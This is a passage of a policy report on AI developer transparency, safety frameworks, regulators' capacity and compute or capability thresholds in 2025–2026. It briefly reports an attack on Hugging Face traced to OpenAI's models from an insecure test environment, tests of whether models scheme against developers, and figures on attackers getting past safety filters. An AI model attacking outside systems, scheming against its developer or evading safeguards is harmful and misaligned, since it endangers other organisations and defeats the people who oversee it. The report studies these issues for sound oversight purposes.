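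Competition may be the hardest difference to overcome. An electricity company with a regional monopoly could share its fix for a fault with neighbouring companies without losing customers, and regulators usually let it recover the cost of safety through its prices. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and guard their methods.

Still, AI developers could copy some of INPO's methods. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. These evaluators could learn much more than an auditor who reads a company's documents. The accord's six signatories could agree to let such evaluators grade all of them by the same standard. The nuclear example suggests that the grades would matter more if insurers used them to set premiums and a regulator could act on the worst grades.

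## How much developers disclose about their safeguards

Concern for its reputation can only restrain a developer if outsiders can find out what it does. Bengio and colleagues found that developers differ widely in how much they share about their safeguards and monitoring. Policymakers therefore have limited evidence on how well safeguards work in everyday use.

A developer can be open about one thing and secretive about another. If it has a filter that stops a model from helping with biological weapons, for example, it could publish:

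- its plan, such as a promise to install the filter before releasing any model that could help a novice
- its test results, such as how much the unfiltered model improved novices' written plans
- the safeguard itself, such as the fact that a second model reads each conversation and blocks dangerous answers
- evidence that the safeguard works, such as how often skilled attackers got past the filter

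Few developers publish evidence that their safeguards work. Customers and regulators need this evidence most, because a developer can plan a safeguard without building it, or build one that doesn't work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies. Eight listed the safeguards they had added to their main model after its initial training, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well these worked. None released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

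Published success rates can also mislead. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to get past it, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. With 100 attempts, the chance is 63%. One developer could therefore report that its filter stops 99% of attempts, and another that one attacker in ten gets through, even if the filters are equally good. Bengio and colleagues compare developers' figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The rate of success within ten attempts fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but was still fairly high.

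Evidence about what happens after a model's release is scattered across many sources. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya of Partnership on AI, a non-profit, had to go through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to find what 13 companies had published about how people use their models and what goes wrong.

### Two indices of AI companies

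The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023, measures only disclosure. For the latest edition, from December 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company, ranging from where it gets its training data to how it reports misuse. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

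The average was 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in May 2024. Part of the fall is due to changes in the index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly. Without them, the average would have been 49.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, withheld figures on computing power and energy use that it had published the year before. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18, Stanford University (2025) reported. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report to the researchers also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Mistral was among those that stopped submitting one, which may explain part of the fall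 in its score.

A company's total score on the index is a poor guide to what it discloses about safeguards, because most of the questions cover other topics. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, partly because it published details of its training data and costs. Anthropic and OpenAI scored only 46 and 35 overall, but each matched IBM's four points on the five questions about safeguards in the model itself.

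The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their conduct as well as their disclosure. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, such as outside testing, protection for whistleblowers and the military use of AI. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averaged the grades.

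The table shows both sets of results. The 17 points in the fourth column are for the transparency index's questions about risks, safeguards in the model and monitoring after release.

| Developer | Transparency index, December 2025 (out of 100) | Change since May 2024 | Points for risks, safeguards and monitoring (out of 17) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
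| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 11 | C+ | C+ |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 6 | C | C |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 12 | C | C+ |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | 2 | F | D |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 3 | D+ | D |
| Alibaba | 26 | New | 0 | D− | D− |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 4 | F | New |
| xAI | 14 | New | 0 | F | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not scored | – | – | D− | D |

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that the December edition of the AI Safety Index covered eight companies. Since then, Meta has risen from sixth to fourth and xAI has dropped from fourth to seventh. OpenAI received a lower grade, but its score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The experts were more concerned that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that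 the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

The AI Safety Index is an imperfect measure of safety. The institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It does not grade how well companies protect their model files, because they rarely publish enough about it. Under separate headings, the index records whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could have excellent filters and still disagree with that statement. The experts include the president of Encode, which sponsored SB 53. None of this makes the grades wrong, but they partly reflect the institute's and the experts' views on policy.

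In both indices, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google disclose more about safety than the other developers in the table. Both indices rely mainly on what the companies have published about themselves, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### What developers publish about a model

A system card is most useful if it appears with the model, when customers are deciding whether to use it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but took about three weeks to publish a model card. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its card in August. Wan and colleagues found that only four of the 13 companies they studied tested a model for risks before release and published the results with the model. California and the EU have since made some of this documentation mandatory.

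The next table first gives Wan and colleagues' findings on the companies' main models of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok 3, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. All seven companies have since released newer models, so the last column gives a weakness that the Future of Life Institute's experts identified from evidence up to June 2026.

| Developer | Risk test results published at release | Outside risk testers named | What it published about safeguards in the model | Points for monitoring after release (out of 7) | Weakness in June 2026 |
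|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | A list matched to risks, with test results | 5 | Outside testing finished after broad internal use |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | A list matched to risks, with test results | 4 | No independent audit |
| Google | No | No | A list | 3 | No formal audit |
| Meta | No | No | No list | 2 | No tests for manipulation |
| xAI | No | No | No list | 0 | No results on automated AI research |
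| DeepSeek | No | No | A list | 0 | Little evidence of risk testing |
| Alibaba | No | No | No list | 0 | Little evidence of risk testing |

Developers earn monitoring points for steps such as paying outsiders who find faults, reporting misuse, and promising not to sue researchers who test a model in good faith.

According to the Future of Life Institute, two of the experts thought OpenAI tested for the broadest range of risks. Another praised Anthropic's tests of whether a model could do AI research on its own or scheme against its developer. But no company had run an uplift study with human participants on the models the experts considered. Anthropic had run one on Claude Opus 4 a year earlier, so developers know how to do it. Without such a study, readers have to guess from a model's test scores how much it would help a person.

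Outside testing is also less independent than it may sound. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their testers, and other companies reveal little about whether testers may publish their findings. Paid testers can still do honest work, but a system card that names a testing organisation without stating who paid it, what access it had and whether it could publish leaves out much of what readers need to know.

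The largest gap in disclosure concerns internal use. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its own use of a model, and it admitted that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The experts criticised OpenAI for this timing but could not make the same specific criticism of companies that had disclosed nothing, so disclosure can make a developer look worse than its competitors.

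*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers could share more by disclosing how they monitor the models they use internally and how thoroughly they have tested those safeguards. They could limit more sensitive details, such as which company processes a model is part of and how much it does without supervision, to trusted outsiders. The paper acknowledges that developers may be reluctant to publish test results that reveal weak safeguards.

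### How safety frameworks differ

Most of the twelve safety frameworks that companies published or updated in 2025 cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that act with little supervision. The frameworks can still differ a lot, as the table shows for the 2025 versions from OpenAI, xAI and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses. The table draws on Bengio and colleagues.

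| | OpenAI | xAI | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself | Malicious use, including weapons and cyberattacks, and loss of control | Malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harm in ordinary use, such as illegal discrimination |
| How it sets thresholds | Describes abilities that would make severe harm easier or open new routes to it | Uses scores on public tests of dangerous abilities | Rates how likely and how severe a harm is where a customer uses the model |
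| What it must do | Add safeguards at the "High" level; stop development at "Critical" until safeguards are good enough | Apply stronger safeguards in high-risk situations | Keep basic controls on every system and add others to suit the use |

Cohere's plan covers the danger of discrimination, such as when a bank uses a model to screen job applicants. OpenAI's plan does not, but it requires safeguards if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, a danger for which Cohere's plan has no threshold. Each plan makes some sense for the company's business, but counting their risk categories would not show this difference.

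xAI's thresholds are the easiest for an outsider to check, because anyone with access to the model can run a public test. But a score may not measure the danger well. If the test questions were in the model's training data, the score could be too high, and if the model has learned to refuse such questions, it could be too low. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. OpenAI's descriptions are closer to the harm that people fear, but they leave the company to decide whether a model fits them.

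Frameworks also need to make clear who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its Safety Advisory Group and xAI for not giving anyone clear authority to decide.

Companies also differ in how much they promise to disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve plans. OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests and its reasons for releasing a model. Amazon scored 75% for its plans to share information about threats with governments and other companies, but seven of the twelve scored 25% or less.

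### Reports under the Hiroshima process

The G7 countries set up the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began publishing companies' reports on how they follow the code. Bengio and colleagues call this the first international system of voluntary public reporting on how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI. At least 20 organisations have filed reports, which cover how they identify, measure and reduce risks and how they protect data.

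The reports vary substantially, partly because the companies do different work. The first group included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as the Japanese telecoms company NTT and Salesforce, which sells business software. A company that mostly builds products for offices has good reason to write more about privacy than about pathogens.

The reports are easier to compare than system cards because every company answers the same questionnaire, but each company decides how much detail to give. Two companies could both write that outside experts test their models, even if one gave its experts a month with an unfiltered model and the other an afternoon with the public product. The reports would be more useful if the questionnaire asked for the length of the test, the version tested and the number of testers.

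### Why some developers disclose more

Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, 12 published tests of their model's abilities, but only four published risk results at release. Developers gain customers by publishing what a model can do, but Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting a risk could increase a company's liability if the risk later harms someone. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer that it publish little about risks.

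Copyright lawsuits also discourage disclosure, because developers do not want to tell authors and publishers exactly what they used for training. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the size or make-up of their training data. Outsiders cannot judge how well a developer has filtered out dangerous biological information if they don't know what the data contained.

Developers also withhold information to protect trade secrets. A developer that has spent billions on computing may not want competitors to know how it divides that computing between projects. This is a good reason to hide how it trained a model, but a weaker reason to hide how often its filters fail, unless the failure rate would reveal its methods.

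Among the companies that declined to submit a report, one told the researchers that its team was too busy and another that it did not consider itself an AI developer. Lack of money is not a convincing excuse. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and reported spending about $7 million to $8 million on its model, scored 72, while Google scored 41.

Writer's high score probably has more to do with its customers than its budget. The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which can ask detailed questions before they sign a contract. Individual chatbot users have no such bargaining power. Wan and colleagues also suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle.

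A company can release a model's weights for anyone to download without being open about its safeguards. The five companies with open-weight models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the other eight, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three open-weight companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) averaged 30.

Open-weight developers also need to disclose different things, because they cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's computer and a skilled user can often remove its safeguards. The most useful test therefore measures what the model can do after an attacker has retrained it. OpenAI ran this kind of test on the open-weight models it released in August 2025 and reported that the retrained versions did not reach its "High" threshold.

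Laws affect how much companies disclose and to whom. China's internet regulator receives companies' security assessments, so it may know more than the public does. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute gave its experts a guide to Chinese rules. It noted that such rules may partly explain why Chinese companies make fewer voluntary commitments. But the institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses frontier risks such as help with biological weapons. A Chinese developer that discloses nothing publicly about these risks may therefore not have told the regulator about them either.

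### Which details would help an attacker

Security is the best reason for secrecy, but it applies to only some of what developers withhold. In the case of a biological weapons filter, the following details could help an attacker:

- the exact wording or patterns that the filter looks for
- the prompts that got past it in tests, at least until the developer has fixed the weakness
- how many suspicious requests an account can make before staff investigate it
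- the correct answers to test questions about growing or spreading a pathogen

Some details about a safety filter would help the public much more than an attacker. A developer could reveal when it tested the filter, how many people tried to defeat it, how long they had, and how often they succeeded. It could also publish how many harmless questions the filter blocks by mistake, who may switch it off, and whether it protects the models that employees use. An attacker might learn from a high failure rate that the filter is worth attacking, but could find that out by trying it. If a failure rate seems too dangerous to publish, the developer could withhold it until it has fixed the weakness, or give it to a regulator.

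How developers protect their model files is a useful test of the security argument, because they have an obvious reason to keep those measures secret. When Wang and colleagues checked the 2023 White House commitments, 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about them. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed some of their measures, partly because the researchers had asked them to. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think companies can give this much detail with little or no loss of security. Some companies seem to have stayed silent only because nobody had pressed them.

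### What a long system card can tell a reader

A long system card is good evidence that a developer has people working on safety and is willing to put claims in writing. Those claims are valuable because other researchers can challenge them, and a court or regulator can compare them with what the company did. But the card's length is a poor measure of the model's safety. A 200-page card may be mostly about the model's abilities, or may describe dozens of tests without explaining why the developer considered the remaining risk acceptable.

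Readers also need to know which version of the model the developer tested, because they can learn little about the public product from a test of the unfiltered model. Even when the public product refuses a request, readers know little about what would happen if someone stole the model's files.

High scores in an index need similar caution. The July 2026 AI Safety Index ranked OpenAI first for assessing risks, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. Six weeks later, Hugging Face announced the attack that turned out to have come from OpenAI's models. The experts had already warned that companies paid too little attention to internal use, but readers could not have learned from OpenAI's grade that its test environment was insecure. The attack does not prove the ranking wrong, because companies that disclose less might have had similar failures without anyone finding out.

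A missing disclosure is hard to interpret. Alibaba scored zero for monitoring because the researchers found no adequate public information, but the company may still watch for misuse. A regulator or customer should ask whether it does, and become more suspicious if the company refuses to give an answer that would not help an attacker.

Outsiders can sometimes check a safeguard without relying on the developer's account. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions, trying to get them to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two models' safeguards held and two failed. FAR.AI could run this test only because the models were available to outsiders. When a company uses a model only internally, the public has to rely on what the company discloses, unless an independent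 tester or a government has access.

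## Whether public institutions can keep pace with deployment

Governments are gaining some access to models, but developers keep replacing those models while officials hire staff and draft rules. By rough measures, developers move much faster than governments.

### The speed of AI and the speed of law

Developers now release leading models a few months apart. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra between the summer and mid-November of 2026.

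To measure how much models improve, the evaluator METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds in half its attempts. METR (2026) put the doubling time of the best models' horizon at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026.

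If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) during a delay of *t* months. The table compares the two rates.

| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 32-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 100-fold |

Laws take at least that long. California's SB 53 was quick partly because it followed a vetoed bill and an expert report. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced the addition of its main disclosure duties only in July 2025, less than six months before they took effect.

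| Law | First proposed | Enforceable from | Total time | Time between signature and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | 26 months |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 3 months |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 12 months |

When New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, when the act was still not in force, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. The European Union is a more extreme case because the first draft of its AI Act came out 19 months before ChatGPT.

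Much of the delay is deliberate. More than half of the RAISE Act's 22 months, and about two-fifths of the AI Act's 63, came after the laws were signed. Companies use this time to prepare, and authorities use it to hire. But legislators can shorten a waiting period far more easily than a negotiation, and large developers that already publish safety frameworks need less time to prepare than most companies.

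### What task length leaves out

Risk need not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks a model can do. A model that answers a single question about a pathogen in a minute may be more dangerous than one that can do a week of accounting. Safeguards can also improve as abilities grow.

A tenfold rise in AI time horizons also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

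The horizons themselves are uncertain, especially the long ones. METR estimated in early 2026 that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. The growth rate seems to be firmer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend under different assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If that also holds for the November estimate, horizons grow between 8-fold and 13-fold during a 12-month delay. The people METR timed on the harder tasks may have been more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

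A more serious concern is that the trend may not describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google reported about their own employees' use of AI. For the same models, at an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam derived the projections from a different index of AI ability, not from METR's own measurements, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss. METR's update also found that models do worse when success is difficult to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff scored evaluations designed by AI and considered none of them useful.

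This is a good reason to doubt forecasts that AI will soon replace whole professions, but it is less reassuring about misuse. A company needs its accounts to be right nearly every time, while a hacker can let a model fail nine times and use the tenth attempt. Success at hacking is also easy to check, and models are improving fastest at tasks with that property.

### How a threshold ages

Laws that apply above a certain amount of training computation become outdated predictably, because developers keep finding ways to produce the same ability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes *C* operations to train now will take *C*/6^*t* after *t* years.

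SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a capability that required 10^26 operations at signing would require only 10^25 by January 2027. A developer could then train a model as capable as those the law was written for with a tenth of the compute needed to reach the threshold.

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. This matters because SB 53 also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer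 rewards a model for good answers.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic as a developer, but not many of its models. One model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to cover a developer, and Anthropic's compliance framework suggests that the company expected the law to apply to it. But the duties to publish transparency reports and report critical incidents apply only to "frontier models", those above that threshold. Anthropic could release a Claude model trained with half that much compute without a transparency report, even if it were the most capable model on the market. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, so California relies on voluntary disclosure for these models.

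A model trained with half the computation of California's threshold would still be above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and face the Act's duties for systemic risk. But as computing gets cheaper, the EU's lower threshold covers more models that are no longer remarkable. Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. A small office could spend much of its time on models that nobody considers dangerous.

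Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying only on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs of training compute had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, widening California's definition of an incident, as Arnold and Llerena propose, would not by itself have made that attack reportable. Outsiders cannot easily check his claim, because developers usually keep their computing figures secret.

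### Staff, access and powers

Even when a model falls within an authority's scope, the authority needs people who can examine it. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the Office's enforcement powers began. The table compares the unit with its counterparts.

| Institution | Staff and money | Access to models | Legal powers |
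|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 36 evaluators in July 2026, and a budget of about €9 million for outside technical help | Can demand it | The Commission can impose fines and restrict or withdraw a model |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | About $10 million from Congress for 2026 | By agreement with developers | None of its own, though its parent department controls exports |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year | By agreement with developers | None, though ministers proposed inspection powers in October 2026 |
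| California's Office of Emergency Services | An agency that mainly handles disasters such as fires and earthquakes | Receives reports and summaries, not models | None, but the Attorney General can sue |
| New York's new office | Part of a large financial regulator | Will receive reports and disclosures, not models | Can write new rules |

Britain probably has the strongest team of public testers, but it cannot compel any company to give them access to its models. The EU's AI Office can compel companies but has about a third as many evaluators. Cooperation could help if British testers examined a model and European officials acted on the results. However, a company that voluntarily shares a model with Britain may stop if the findings lead to a fine from the EU.

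Several of these institutions also rely on the same outside experts. METR gives technical assistance to the AI Office, works with the UK institute and belongs to a consortium run by the American standards agency. It tests models with access and computing credits that the developers provide. Adding up the institutions' capacity therefore overstates how many people are available, and losing one developer's cooperation could weaken several institutions at once.

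An evaluator with good access may still be unable to show others the evidence for its findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That reason is legitimate, but the redactions mean that legislators who want to know whether AI progress is about to accelerate have to trust METR's conclusions or obtain the evidence under a law that protects confidential material.

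Testing before release comes too late for some purposes. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes Anthropic charts of three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. An institution that tests only models that are public or about to be released examines an earlier generation than the one the company's staff are using.

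### How authorities learned of the July incident

No public authority discovered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told the European Commission about it before telling the public, but the Commission could not enforce a demand for information until 12 days after OpenAI's public statement.

California took longer to seek its own information. Its Attorney General served his subpoena about ten weeks after that statement. Officials in both places learned of the attack quickly because the companies involved chose to disclose it. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion and OpenAI had stayed silent, none of the institutions in the table would have had a routine way to find out.

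### Europe's postponed rules

The EU has also missed some of its own deadlines. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and the EU's legislators agreed. The rules will now apply from December 2027 to most such systems, and from August 2028 to AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

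The Commission sought to delay the rules because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies were supposed to follow, and many national governments had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise these systems. The standards would explain, for example, how to show that a hiring tool is accurate enough. Without them, enforcing the rules on time would have meant asking companies to meet undefined requirements, in some countries without an authority to answer their questions.

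So the postponement was defensible, but it means that someone whom a faulty hiring tool rejects in 2027, for example, will not have the protection the EU had promised for 2026. The delay does not affect the rules for general-purpose models, where the Commission itself is the supervisor and a code of practice takes the place of formal standards. This suggests that Europe's problem was partly the design of its rules, which needed 27 governments and several standards committees to be ready at the same time.

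### Rules that change with the models

One way to keep a law current is to let a regulator change its threshold. The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. On 18 November 2026, the state announced "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

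To its credit, Anthropic has recommended since June that laws for large developers use a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although it thinks this would affect its own models more than most competitors'. The change would close the present gap, but a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would offset it in only about 15 months.

A regulator could instead lower the compute threshold by a factor of six every year. Starting from 10^26 operations, it would reach about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years, not much more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By then a university might be able to train a covered model. That may be the right result if the ability in question is dangerous, because anyone who can afford the training could then produce it. Otherwise, the regulator would have to oversee many harmless models. Tests based on a developer's revenue or research spending go out of date more slowly,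 but they can miss a small company with an unusually efficient method.

Scheduled revision works better for the details of a rule than for its scope. The EU's code of practice is due for review at least every two years. At the current rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow a hundredfold in that time. More frequent reviews are possible, though the first version took about ten months to write and came out two months late. The drafters could shorten the work by revising one part at a time, such as the methods for testing hacking skills.

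A law could also base a developer's duties on what its model can do. It might require strong filters on any model that substantially helps novices with biological weapons, however little computing was used to train it. A developer could test for this with an uplift study, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests simulating the main steps of an attack. Such a rule wouldn't become outdated as computing gets more efficient, and it would apply directly to the capabilities people fear.

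A legal threshold based on AI capabilities depends on accurate tests, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track" for the role that policymakers expect them to play. Even METR's time-horizon measure, among the best available, would make a poor legal threshold. ErnestScribbler found that one plausible kind of error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model with a measured horizon of 27 hours could therefore have a true horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that range covers almost nine months of progress, during which a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

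Rules also cannot require tests only for models with dangerous abilities, because nobody knows whether a model has those abilities until someone tests it. It is probably most workable to use computing, spending or revenue to decide which developers must test, and the test results to decide what safeguards they need. A crude threshold does little damage if it only triggers a test, but much more if it exempts models below it from every duty.

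Expiry dates address the opposite danger, that an obsolete rule stays in force because nobody repeals it. If a law lapses after three years, legislators have to review it to keep it in force. But they may just as easily fail to renew a good law. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, lapsed on 30 September 2025 despite support from both parties, and Congress did not revive it until November. An expiry date makes more sense for a particular test or number than for the basic duty to manage severe risks, because if that duty lapsed, only the companies' own promises would remain.

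### Limits on capability

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different approach on 30 November 2026. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. The limits would rise as safeguards improved rather than on a fixed schedule.

The proposal needs a way to measure ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, had already argued for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower for better models. If *p* is the probability a model gives to the actual next word, its loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4.

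Perplexity has advantages for an authority with few staff. It is a single number that testers can calculate after pretraining, the first stage of training, long before a release. It also shows when progress speeds up or slows down. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Developers too can therefore reach a capability limit sooner than they expected. A limit that looked ten years away on the old trend would be about 17 months away on the new one.

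In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Developers could also game it, and a cap on loss would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where the cap would not apply.

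In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap that stopped pretraining from improving might therefore halve the speed of progress at most. If the same were true of task length, it would rise roughly threefold during a 12-month delay instead of tenfold, which would help legislators considerably. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, and it probably overstates how much a cap would slow progress, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would move their money and staff to whatever was still allowed.

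A shared limit would also need a shared test. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that OpenAI and Anthropic calculated their published figures on different texts and in different units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. An independent body would have to keep a secret text and run it through each company's unreleased models. If the text leaked, a developer could train on it and ruin the measurement. Kaplan says each company would adopt the plan's limits for itself, so without an independent body the plan would be another voluntary commitment, though one with a numerical limit.

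Kaplan's objections are strong against using perplexity alone but much weaker against using it as a warning. A rule could require a company to notify an authority and begin wider tests after a sudden drop in loss, regardless of what capabilities the model later showed.

### The danger of making rules too fast

Rules made in a hurry can contain mistakes, and some people think legislators should therefore not try to keep up at all. But even a short consultation can catch such mistakes, as it did in China. The country's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and had final ones in force by August, faster than any of the laws in the table. The draft would have made providers guarantee that their training data was true and accurate, which no developer of a large model could do. After companies and academics objected, the regulator changed this to a duty to take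 effective measures to improve the data.

Hurried officials may also rely on whoever has a draft ready, usually a company, as they did with Mark Zuckerberg's draft of the White House accord. But slower procedures don't keep companies out. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, and each extra month of negotiation gives a well-funded lobby more chances to meet with legislators. Publishing drafts and the comments on them protects against capture better than delay does.

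The harm a mistaken rule does also depends on the kind of rule. A bad reporting form wastes some of companies' time, and officials can change it the next year. But if officials prescribe the wrong safeguard, every developer may build it, and attackers will know what to expect. This is a reason to move quickly on access, reporting and emergency powers to stop a release, and to take more time over technical standards.

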